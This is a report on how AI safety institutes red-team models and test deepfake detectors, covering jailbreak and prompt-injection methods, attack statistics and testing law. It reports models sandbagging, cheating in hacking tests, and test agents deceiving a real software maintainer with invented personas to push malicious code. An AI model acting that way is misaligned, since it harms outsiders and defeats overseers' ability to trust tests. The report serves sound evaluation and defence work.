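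The organisers next decide which product to attack, which methods to forbid, when to stop, and whom to call if something goes wrong. Testing the live product shows how its real defences respond, but it can disrupt the service for customers. If the product learns from its users, the attacks could also damage it. Testing a separate copy is safer, but the results may differ from those of the live product. Institutes' tests carry risks too. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

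Testers can have different levels of access. In black-box testing, they know nothing about how the system works inside, like most outside attackers. In white-box testing, they have its design and sometimes its weights, which lets them tailor attacks to its defences. Grey-box testing falls in between. A company that rents its language model from another firm can usually run only black-box tests on the model, though it can examine its own software more closely.

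Three kinds of attacker can take part:

- Experts adapt to each answer and understand what a flaw could lead to, but there are few of them. Japan's institute wants the people who plan the attacks to be independent of those who run the product.
- Members of the public bring numbers and variety. In a month-long contest in 2025, backed by the UK's institute, people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models whose names the organisers hid. They were trying to trigger 44 harmful behaviours for a share of $171,800 in prizes, according to the organiser, Gray Swan (2025).
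- Automated attackers work fastest. Simple tools replay known attacks, while AI agents take a goal, write their own attacks and sometimes find routes that experts missed.

Automated tools also report many successes that aren't real, so Japan's institute recommends that experts check them by hand.

### From the first attempt to the retest

Japan's institute suggests attacking in three rounds. The team first tries a wide range of known methods on the model to see which work, then adapts those to the harm it is testing for. Finally, it attacks the whole product, because other safeguards may stop a model's bad answer from reaching anyone. If the voice-cloning program's assistant agrees to a forbidden request but a later filter blocks the recording, the safeguards as a whole have held.

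Some attacks make a model's tendency to follow instructions conflict with its safety rules. Others put a request into a form that the safeguards don't recognise. In indirect attacks, the harmful instructions are in a document or web page that the model reads while doing another task, so the user may be the victim.

A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so an attack that fails once may succeed on a later try. An attack that works 5% of the time will probably fail on a single try, but the chance of at least one success is about 40% over 10 independent tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and more than 99% over 100. Japan's AI Safety Institute therefore advises teams to decide in advance how often to repeat each attack.

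Grading can change the result as much as the attacks do. Suppose testers attack the voice-cloning program 1,000 times, with 50 attempts on each of 20 people's voices. They get 40 recognisable clones, of which 15 are good enough to fool a colleague. The attack success rate is 4% if any recognisable clone counts and 1.5% if only those that could fool a colleague count. If the 40 clones are of 12 different people, the testers have also succeeded against 60% of their targets. All three figures are correct, so the testers have to explain in their report what they counted. Graders also need training and written rules for borderline cases, or two of them may grade the same recording differently.

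The team then rates how serious each flaw is by combining the likelihood of a successful attack with the damage it could do. In the Japanese method, the attackers describe what the flaw lets someone do to the system, and the product's managers estimate the consequences for the business. Even a minor flaw may need fixing. For example, a model that reveals its hidden instructions may harm nobody directly, but an attacker can use those instructions to prepare a better attack.

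The report to the developer describes what the testers tried, the exact inputs and answers, why they counted each success, and whether the company's staff noticed the attack. It also suggests remedies and lists any high-risk attacks the team decided not to carry out for ethical or legal reasons. If the team finds something urgent, it tells the developer immediately.

The developer fixes the worst flaws first, often with a temporary measure while it works on a permanent one. Japan's institute recommends several layers of defence, such as filters on both inputs and outputs, because no single measure is reliable. The team can then replay the logged attacks to check the fix, and should also try reworded versions, because a filter may block only the wording in the log.

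Red-teaming should start before release, but one round isn't enough. Attackers find new methods, and an update can reopen an old flaw.

### What each institute's guidance is for

Japan's guide is a manual for companies that build products on language models. It covers the whole product, including databases and plug-ins. A company that follows it ends up with a ranked list of flaws.

The UK's institute asks developers for an argument that their safeguards are good enough. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps:

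1. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent, and which attackers it has in mind.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep dangerous users out altogether, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. It collects evidence that they work, for instance from red-teaming, with outsiders either doing the tests or checking the results.
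4. It plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and ideally publishes its reasons, with sensitive details removed.

The voice-cloning company could follow Japan's guide to find flaws in its system, then use the results as evidence in the British process. A newly found jailbreak would be one more item on the Japanese list of flaws, but it could undermine the whole case for release in the British process. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute's May 2025 follow-up, gives an example of a full safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

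The developer still makes the final decision, and it has an interest in finding its own evidence sufficient. Outside reviewers reduce this problem only if the developer lets them see enough and takes their criticism seriously.

In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, often in a controlled environment and with developers, and required NIST to write guidelines. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST had already published its profile of generative AI risks, which divides red teams into those made up of the public, experts, a mixture of the two, or people working with AI. The US institute's draft guidelines on misuse resemble the British principles but also cover theft of the model. NIST also ran an online pilot of public red-teaming in autumn 2024.

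The institutes' guidance is voluntary, and companies largely set their own pass marks, so two companies can both follow it and still produce results that aren't comparable.

### Singapore's tests across languages

Singapore has contributed a way for several countries to test the same models. For its first challenge, in late 2024, IMDA brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, and more than 300 people took part online. They looked for cultural stereotypes in four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*.

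The experts first agreed on the main kinds of bias in each country, and India's team added caste to its list. IMDA then designed a scoring system that rewarded varied prompts over repetitive ones, trained annotators to grade the answers, and analysed the results. Local experts helped define what counted as harmful, since an answer that seems innocent in one country may be offensive in another.

The testers wrote as ordinary users and didn't try to trick the models. They still collected 1,335 biased answers in half a day, 86% of them after a single prompt. Questions that invited praise, such as which region has the prettiest people, were particularly effective at eliciting bias.

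About 69% of the biased answers came from prompts in regional languages. This suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English, but the share also depends on how many prompts the testers wrote in each language, so it isn't a success rate. IMDA notes that the testers' language skills also influenced the figure.

The second challenge, in January 2026, measured success rates directly. More than 80 testers from 14 countries, including a team from Japan's institute, spent three hours trying to extract secrets from seven simulated apps, in English and in a regional language. IMDA hid a different secret for each tester so that testers couldn't share answers. The table shows what share of attempts succeeded for each type of attack.

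| What the attack exploits | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in how well the app understands wording and dialects | 48% | 59% |
| The way software splits text into tokens | 22% | 53% |
| Politeness, authority and social norms | 38% | 26% |
| Instructions wrapped inside another task | 46% | 47% |

The regional versions did much worse against attacks on how software processes text, and better against social attacks. The Vietnamese testers' successful strategy didn't work as well on apps in other languages. As with deepfake detectors, good results in one language are weak evidence about the others, and India's team tested only Hindi and English. The comparison is imperfect because the seven apps were the same in both languages, so testers could use what they learned in one half of the challenge in the other.

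Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to make results from benchmarks and red-teaming easier to reproduce and compare. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. ISO still listed it as under development in June 2026.

It covers only systems that take in text and produce text, so it won't help anyone testing a voice cloner or an image generator. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42119-7, may be more useful for those systems. It deals only with red-teaming, and ISO describes its guidance as independent of any particular technology.

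### When a successful test is a crime

Testers of image and video generators need to know whether the programs will produce sexual images of real people or of children. Testers can record most kinds of harmful text and store it securely, but a successful test of an image generator may create a picture that is illegal to make or possess.

In the UK, it is a crime to make, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask for one, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*. Testers can partly avoid the problem with adults by using pictures of consenting volunteers, but there is no equivalent workaround for children.

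The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) states that the law blocked companies from testing whether their models could generate child sexual abuse images, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they did. Companies therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

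The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, allows the government to create a defence for authorised testers. It would cover tests for child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government's memorandum, written while the bill was before Parliament, explains how the scheme would work:

1. A minister drafts regulations that create the defence, and Parliament has to approve them.
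2. The minister authorises particular testers. The government has named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates, and the power also extends to officials, which could include the AI Security Institute's staff.
3. Authorised testers may investigate whether somebody built a program to make prohibited images, or whether it could be used to make them.
4. They must follow conditions, for example on how they carry out the tests, and may have to pay a fee.
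5. If they break the conditions, the minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulations can also make a breach a crime punishable by a fine.

Parliament votes on the regulations but not on each authorisation, so ministers can add a tester quickly when a new generator appears. The main danger, which the government acknowledges, is that an authorised tester mishandles the images, so the regulations can include criminal penalties.

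Under the same Act, it is a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed for child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This makes the testing defence more important, because an investigator who downloads such a generator to study it would possess it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) includes a defence for people who act to prevent or investigate crime, but they have to prove it in court. Authorisation would give testers much more certainty before they start. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026.

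Authorised testing can help a developer strengthen its own generator before release, but it does much less against offenders who download a model and retrain it on abuse images.

The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes the testing defence as a power to permit testing, so the Act does not itself authorise anyone to test. A developer without authorisation can probably still test the filter that reads users' requests, with the generator disconnected so that it produces no images. But this doesn't show what the generator would produce if a request got past the filter.

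## What red-teaming by institutes has found and what it can prove

Nearly 2,000 people took part in a 2025 public contest backed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They tried to make 22 AI models, acting as agents in simulated jobs, break the rules of those jobs, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. AI software judged the attempts first, and AISI's experts could decide appeals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, reports over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts, or roughly 3.4%.

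This figure understates how vulnerable the agents were, because it includes every failed try before a success. Attacks succeeded in 12.7% of user sessions, which is the paper's own measure. Direct requests succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and indirect attacks, hidden in material such as a web page, in 27.1%. By the end, attackers had succeeded against every model on every behaviour they targeted.

The organisers then picked 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. One attack per behaviour triggered 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten per behaviour triggered close to 100% on most models.

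AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that more capable models were not much harder to attack. Differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in robustness between models. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

A later contest had a similar success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts on 13 models, or about 3.2%. The organisers shared the data with the British and American institutes. The two rates are weak evidence about progress, because the second contest used different tasks and only indirect attacks, which succeeded more often than direct ones in 2025.

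### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's red team measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 they had found one in every system whose safeguards they tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

For one system, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a flaw that was already public. For another, released six months later, experts needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

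The comparison covers only two unnamed systems, which may come from different companies. Both tests also concerned biological misuse, one of the areas companies defend best. Simple jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some other recent systems, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team said the latest models take from 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak, depending on the company. The figures therefore show what a determined company can achieve, but not that safeguards in general have improved fortyfold.

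Attackers' tools improve too. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Indian Express reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that the institute's red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. By then, the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

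The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. The testers found several ways to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that measured its hacking ability but not its safeguards.

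The American institute has published less on its own. In 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, released a benchmark developed with the institute. It is a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes, and it is not red-teaming. Scale ran the questions on about 30 models, which usually answered even when they recognised a question as risky, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

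### A hacking test with the safeguards off

AISI's best-known result of 2026 comes from a capability evaluation rather than a safeguard test.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. Earlier test networks contained a deliberately planted route for an attacker, but this one had none. The models had to take over the computers in the research department without having any login details. Published in December, the results were:

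| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had turned off the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public versions. The network had automatic protection software but no staff watching for intruders, and some Windows security features were off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to shield. The NCSC therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

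The result also doesn't show how easily a criminal could get the same help from the version of GPT-6.2 Astra on sale, because that depends on the safeguards that AISI had switched off. But it does show that jailbreaking the model could give somebody a tool that carries out intrusions automatically, for the price of a few hours' work by a human expert.

In a capability test, success is stronger evidence than failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a model that completes a task has certainly shown it can do at least that much. A failure may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI calls its December result a minimum and had expected no model released in 2026 to pass the test. In September,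 the security company Irregular had reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved none of the company's hardest challenges, which use real software and hardware. The two results don't conflict because the targets differ, but anyone who took the September failure as a limit on the model's abilities would have underestimated it.

### From "we found no jailbreak" to "the safeguards hold"

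Safeguard tests have the same asymmetry. One working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail. When a red team finds none, the conclusion that the safeguards hold requires five further premises:

1. The testers would have recognised a success.
2. The model and filters they tested are the ones people will use.
3. The model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use.
4. The testers made enough attempts to find an attack that works only rarely.
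5. Their attacks were as good as those that real attackers will try.

It is hard to tell whether a jailbreak has worked. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), five AI models judged the same 6,840 answers, which an automated scorer had already flagged as harmful. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of them harmful, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20% harmful. A red team using Gemini as its judge could therefore report far fewer jailbreaks than a team using GPT-6, even if both tested the same model.

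The tested product can change within weeks. Institutes often test a pre-release version, and a company may add a filter or retrain the model afterwards. Users can also combine the model with tools the testers didn't have.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI placed an agent inside one of its closed test environments and found that, despite AISI's precautions, the agent could work out the institute's name and infer who was operating it. If a model refused more often when it recognised a test, its safeguards would look stronger than they are. In capability tests, a model might sandbag, meaning it deliberately does worse than it could. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to, but as of December 2025 it had not detected a model doing so unprompted.

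Cheating can distort results in the other direction, because a tester who counts only solved tasks would overestimate the hacking skill of a model that cheats. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models it examined, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had broken the rules in its hacking tests, for example by searching for the solution online or attacking the testing software. They did so in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that the models called this behaviour wrong less than half the time when asked.

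### How much 300 failures prove

Whether the testers made enough attempts is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts don't affect one another. The chance that n attempts all fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The testers want the largest p that is still plausible after n failures. By convention, they look for the value at which so many failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

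(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failures, the upper limit is about 1%, because a higher true rate would produce 300 failures in a row less than one time in 20.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Successes per million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
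| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A popular chatbot receives far more than a million messages a day. If a million of them were attempts to get forbidden help, about 1,000 would succeed even at a success rate of 0.1%.

Even the 2025 contest was small by this standard. Its 1.8 million attempts covered 22 models and 44 behaviours, an average of about 1,860 per combination. Even if every attempt on one combination had failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as 0.16%.

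The rule of three also helps interpret an outside test from July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built jailbreaks by combining 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one area, such as biological weapons or hacking. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model and found none that was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 1,000 were a fair sample, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so that could mean as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

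For a model that resisted every attack, Timm and colleagues estimate the least an attacker would probably have to spend using the same method, but they don't claim that the two models are secure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the project's announcement, puts the minimum spend at about $14,000.

### Attackers who learn from a refusal

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. Real attackers read the refusal, change their approach and try again, so their chance of success can rise with each attempt. Franco measured how much this matters by using an AI model to attack Fable 5 in several ways. An attack counted as successful if at least four of the five judges rated the answer harmful.

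| Attack on Fable 5 | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises of the request | 46,956 | 17 | 0.04% |
| One persuasive rewording | 7,826 | 33 | 0.4% |
| Repeated rewording in response to the model's answers | 7,826 | 393 | 5.0% |

A tester who made 300 attempts with fixed disguises would have about a 90% chance of seeing no successes. The rule of three would then put the success rate below 1%, which would be correct for that kind of attack. But an attacker who adapts would succeed in about 5% of attempts. Each adaptive attempt contains several messages, so the difference in success rate per message is smaller, though most successes came after only one or two rounds of rewording.

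Human skill has a similar effect. When Timm and colleagues had experts choose the combinations instead of a random search, using the same stock of techniques, the share of universal jailbreaks rose from 6% to 77% for xAI's Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted all 500 expert combinations. Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to the target's answers, so their result and Franco's can both be right.

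Attackers also share what they find. If somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, other people's first attempts with it may almost always work until the company blocks it. In the 2025 contest, attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones. A million attempts by the public are therefore far from independent.

Testers' own attempts can also be too alike. If a red team tries 300 versions of one idea and the model's filter catches that idea, the 300 failures are little more evidence than a single failure. Varied attacks are better evidence, and so is a record of how long skilled people searched before they succeeded or gave up. AISI's measure of expert time partly avoids this problem because it counts the whole search, including what the experts learned along the way. But somebody with a better method might need less than the seven hours AISI's experts took.

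According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves in a real conversation, where a user can gradually change the context.

### Why test anyway, and whether fixes last

A red team can find faults that the developer then fixes, but it can't prove that a model is safe. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team reports and then tell the team what they did. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of this work with the British and American institutes.

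In June 2026, the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's models after a report of a jailbreak in Fable 5. Anthropic objected that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks of this kind. The restrictions ended after 18 days, and the model returned with a new filter. According to the security company F5, Anthropic reports that the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of its tests but also flags some legitimate programming requests. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique.

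OpenAI also replays old jailbreaks against its new models. It reports that in its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI chose both the attacks and the judges.

Results from outside retests are more mixed. Timm and colleagues' experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many in the newer model as before, or more. xAI had apparently strengthened the safeguards in one area and neglected the rest.

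Robustness can also get worse from one version to the next. Franco attacked Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 with the same harmful requests and the same judges. Across the two kinds of attack that both models faced, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 8.2%. Most of the increase came from a single persuasive rewording, which worked on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. Still, a company can't assume that a new version has kept the old one's defences, which is a good reason to test every release.

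Red-teaming also makes attacks more expensive if companies act on the findings. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with more than $14,000 for the two models that held up. An amateur might pay a few hundred dollars but not $14,000. But an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards that can still do the task, so strong safeguards on Fable 5 do little against someone who can use Grok instead.

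Openly released models are a harder problem because anyone can remove their safeguards. AISI estimated in 2026 that the best of them perform on hacking tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Safeguards on the leading models therefore delay wide access to the same abilities, and AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" in which governments and companies can prepare. After the December test, the NCSC told British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix serious weaknesses within hours. It expects open models to have similar hacking abilities during 2027.

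That advice depended on comparing models over time. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on an earlier AISI test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI, it completed 22 steps on average. Eight months later, two models solved a harder network every time. Such comparisons work best when the test stays the same, but models eventually solve it and the institute has to build another.

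### Access, time and secrecy

AISI depends on the companies for early access to models and for versions with the developer's filters switched off. Anyone with an account can attack the public version of a model, as Franco did, so AISI could still look for jailbreaks after the release if a company withdrew from its voluntary agreement. But it would lose its best way to measure what the model can do without safeguards.

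Access can also be uneven between governments. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test it. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

Testers often have little time. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release. Those four days were enough to show that the model could hack the simulated network. They would also be enough to find a jailbreak that takes experts seven hours, but probably not one that takes several weeks, and attackers have months to search once the model is on sale.

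The White House has asked the leading developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but it doesn't plan to publish how it assesses them. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that safety advocates object, but defends the secrecy, partly because the government may learn things about hacking that it wants to keep private.

Institutes have good reasons to keep some results confidential, since a published jailbreak would help attackers until the developer fixed it. AISI also leaves out the details of its riskiest tasks. But the *Frontier AI Trends Report* also withholds the names of the models, so a hospital choosing between two chatbots can't tell which one took ten minutes to jailbreak and which took seven hours. Timm and colleagues named the models they tested and sent the full jailbroken conversations only to the companies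 concerned. An institute could do the same, though companies might then be less willing to give it early access to their models.

### When the test reached real people

AISI discovered on 28 July 2026 that its test agents had acted against outsiders, after its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It stopped the test within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

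In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented harm.

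Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and none of them broke out of the test environment. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. But the agents behaved similarly in runs where the task was solvable, so the error is only part of the explanation. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and its instructions did not forbid the agents to use the internet against outsiders.

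AISI can't say for certain when the agents knew they were dealing with real people. If an agent took the maintainer for part of the simulation, the incident is weaker evidence about how it would treat people it knew to be real. If it knew the maintainer was real, its behaviour is much more worrying. Testers have the same difficulty with any model that might recognise a test, but here mistaking a real person for a simulated one could have harmed outsiders.

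AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and announced in October that it could resume most of its work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how the institute designs its tests. The institute also planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In September, AISI reported new simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

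Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran the December test without internet access. This protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker could look things up and download tools.

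## How the institutes have taken up detection and marking

AI safety institutes have done much less with deepfake detection and marking than with red-teaming. What they have done is also harder to judge, because "adopting" one of these techniques can mean four different things:

- funding research, where a government pays somebody to develop or study a tool that may never work
- publishing guidance, where it explains what the techniques can do and how to use them, without obliging anyone to follow the advice
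- testing tools, where it measures how often a detector is right or how well a watermark survives
- using or requiring tools, where officials rely on them in their own work or a law obliges companies to use them

Governments don't always take these steps in that order. A law can require platforms to look for synthetic content before anyone has measured whether their software can find it. A research grant doesn't help the accountant with the suspicious voice message until somebody has finished a detector, tested it and built it into a bank's phone system or a messaging app.

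| Example | Kind of adoption | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Three Indian deepfake detectors | Funding research | IndiaAI Mission |
| India's labelling rules | Requiring tools | IT ministry |
| Two British grants on misinformation | Funding research | AI Security Institute |
| British framework for evaluating detectors | Testing tools | Government, with Microsoft |
| US report on synthetic content | Publishing guidance | NIST and the US institute |
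| US tests of detectors | Testing tools | NIST |
| Australian and South Korean research money | Funding research | Australia's science agency and South Korea's institute |
| International research agenda | Publishing guidance, for researchers | The network of institutes |

The institutes mostly fund research and publish guidance. Ministries and regulators write the requirements.

### India's institute on paper

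In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house of India's parliament, asked whether the planned AI safety institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would choose the institute's members. The written reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), listed progress on the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, and mentioned a consultation on the institute's scope and operating model, but answered neither question directly.

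The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute the following month. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), it would have a hub-and-spoke structure, with universities, companies and other partners joining a central hub to take on projects. Research would use Indian datasets and reflect the country's social and linguistic diversity. Detectors lose accuracy on languages missing from their training data, so this research could fill a gap.

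Unlike India's institute, the British institute tests models with its own staff. India's structure is cheaper to start because the experts already have university jobs. But a hub with few testers of its own can't easily check what its partners deliver, and the partners who build the tools may be the only people in the programme qualified to judge the tools.

The government's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published that November, assign the institute technical validation and safety research and leave strategic oversight to a governance group and an expert committee. That makes the institute an adviser, which probably answers O'Brien's question. The IT ministry has since set up both the group and the committee, the group in April 2026, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026). The government's plans for the institute also include tools for authenticating content.

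It is less clear whether India's institute exists yet. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work. But in October Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, said the mission would add safety projects after the institute's "formal constitution", according to *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026). A few days earlier, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) had warned that without one, other countries would decide what AI safety means for the developing world. India therefore has a plan and funded projects, but apparently no formally established institute.

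Safety is also a small part of the wider programme. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,372 crore (about 104 billion) rupees, or roughly US$1 billion. Figures in Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* show that 44% of this pays for computing power, 19% for AI models and 2% for datasets. The remaining 35% covers the mission's four other parts, including Safe and Trusted AI.

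### Thirteen projects, three deepfake detectors

The Safe and Trusted AI programme has chosen its projects through two open calls. By December 2024 the first had produced eight projects, covering bias, privacy, explaining AI decisions, and auditing, but none on detecting or marking synthetic content. One project, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, is relevant to safeguards because it works on machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget something specific. According to PIB, the Indian government's press office, the project aims to do this in openly released models with as little damage as possible to their other abilities. If it works, developers could remove a harmful ability from a model before releasing its weights, instead of relying on filters that anyone can switch off.

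The second call opened on 10 December 2024, and its themes included deepfake detection, stress testing, and watermarking and labelling. More than 400 universities, start-ups, research bodies and civil society groups sent in proposals. Ten months later a committee chose five of them, as announced in the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

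| Project | Who builds it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Saakshya | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras | Detecting deepfakes and explaining the verdict |
| AI Vishleshak | IIT Mandi and the forensic service of Himachal Pradesh | Detecting audiovisual deepfakes and forged handwritten signatures |
| Real-Time Voice Deepfake Detection System | IIT Kharagpur | Detecting synthetic speech as it arrives |
| Evaluating Gender Bias in Agriculture LLMs | Digital Futures Lab and Karya | Measuring gender bias in language models used in farming |
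| Anvil | Globals ITES and the Indian Institute of Information Technology, Dharwad | Testing the security of language models and other generative AI |

Saakshya, whose name means "evidence", is the most ambitious of the detectors. Patrika's *अब डीपफेक की हकीकत खोलेगा जोधपुर-मद्रास IIT का ‘साक्ष्य’*, a Hindi newspaper report, explains how it should work:

1. Several AI agents examine different parts of a file, such as its picture and its sound.
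2. The system looks up information from reliable sources when it needs it, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.
3. It combines the agents' findings into one judgement of how credible the file is.
4. It shows the evidence behind the judgement and suggests how to respond.

Looking things up is a sensible addition. The analysts who sorted circulating deepfakes for Deepfake-Eval-2024 also relied on tracing clips to their source, which can settle a case when the picture alone can't. Searching will help most with public videos, such as a politician's speech that broadcasters also filmed, and can do little with a private voice message, because no outside source will have a copy. An explanation can also make a wrong verdict more persuasive, so the developers would need to test whether people make better decisions when they read it.

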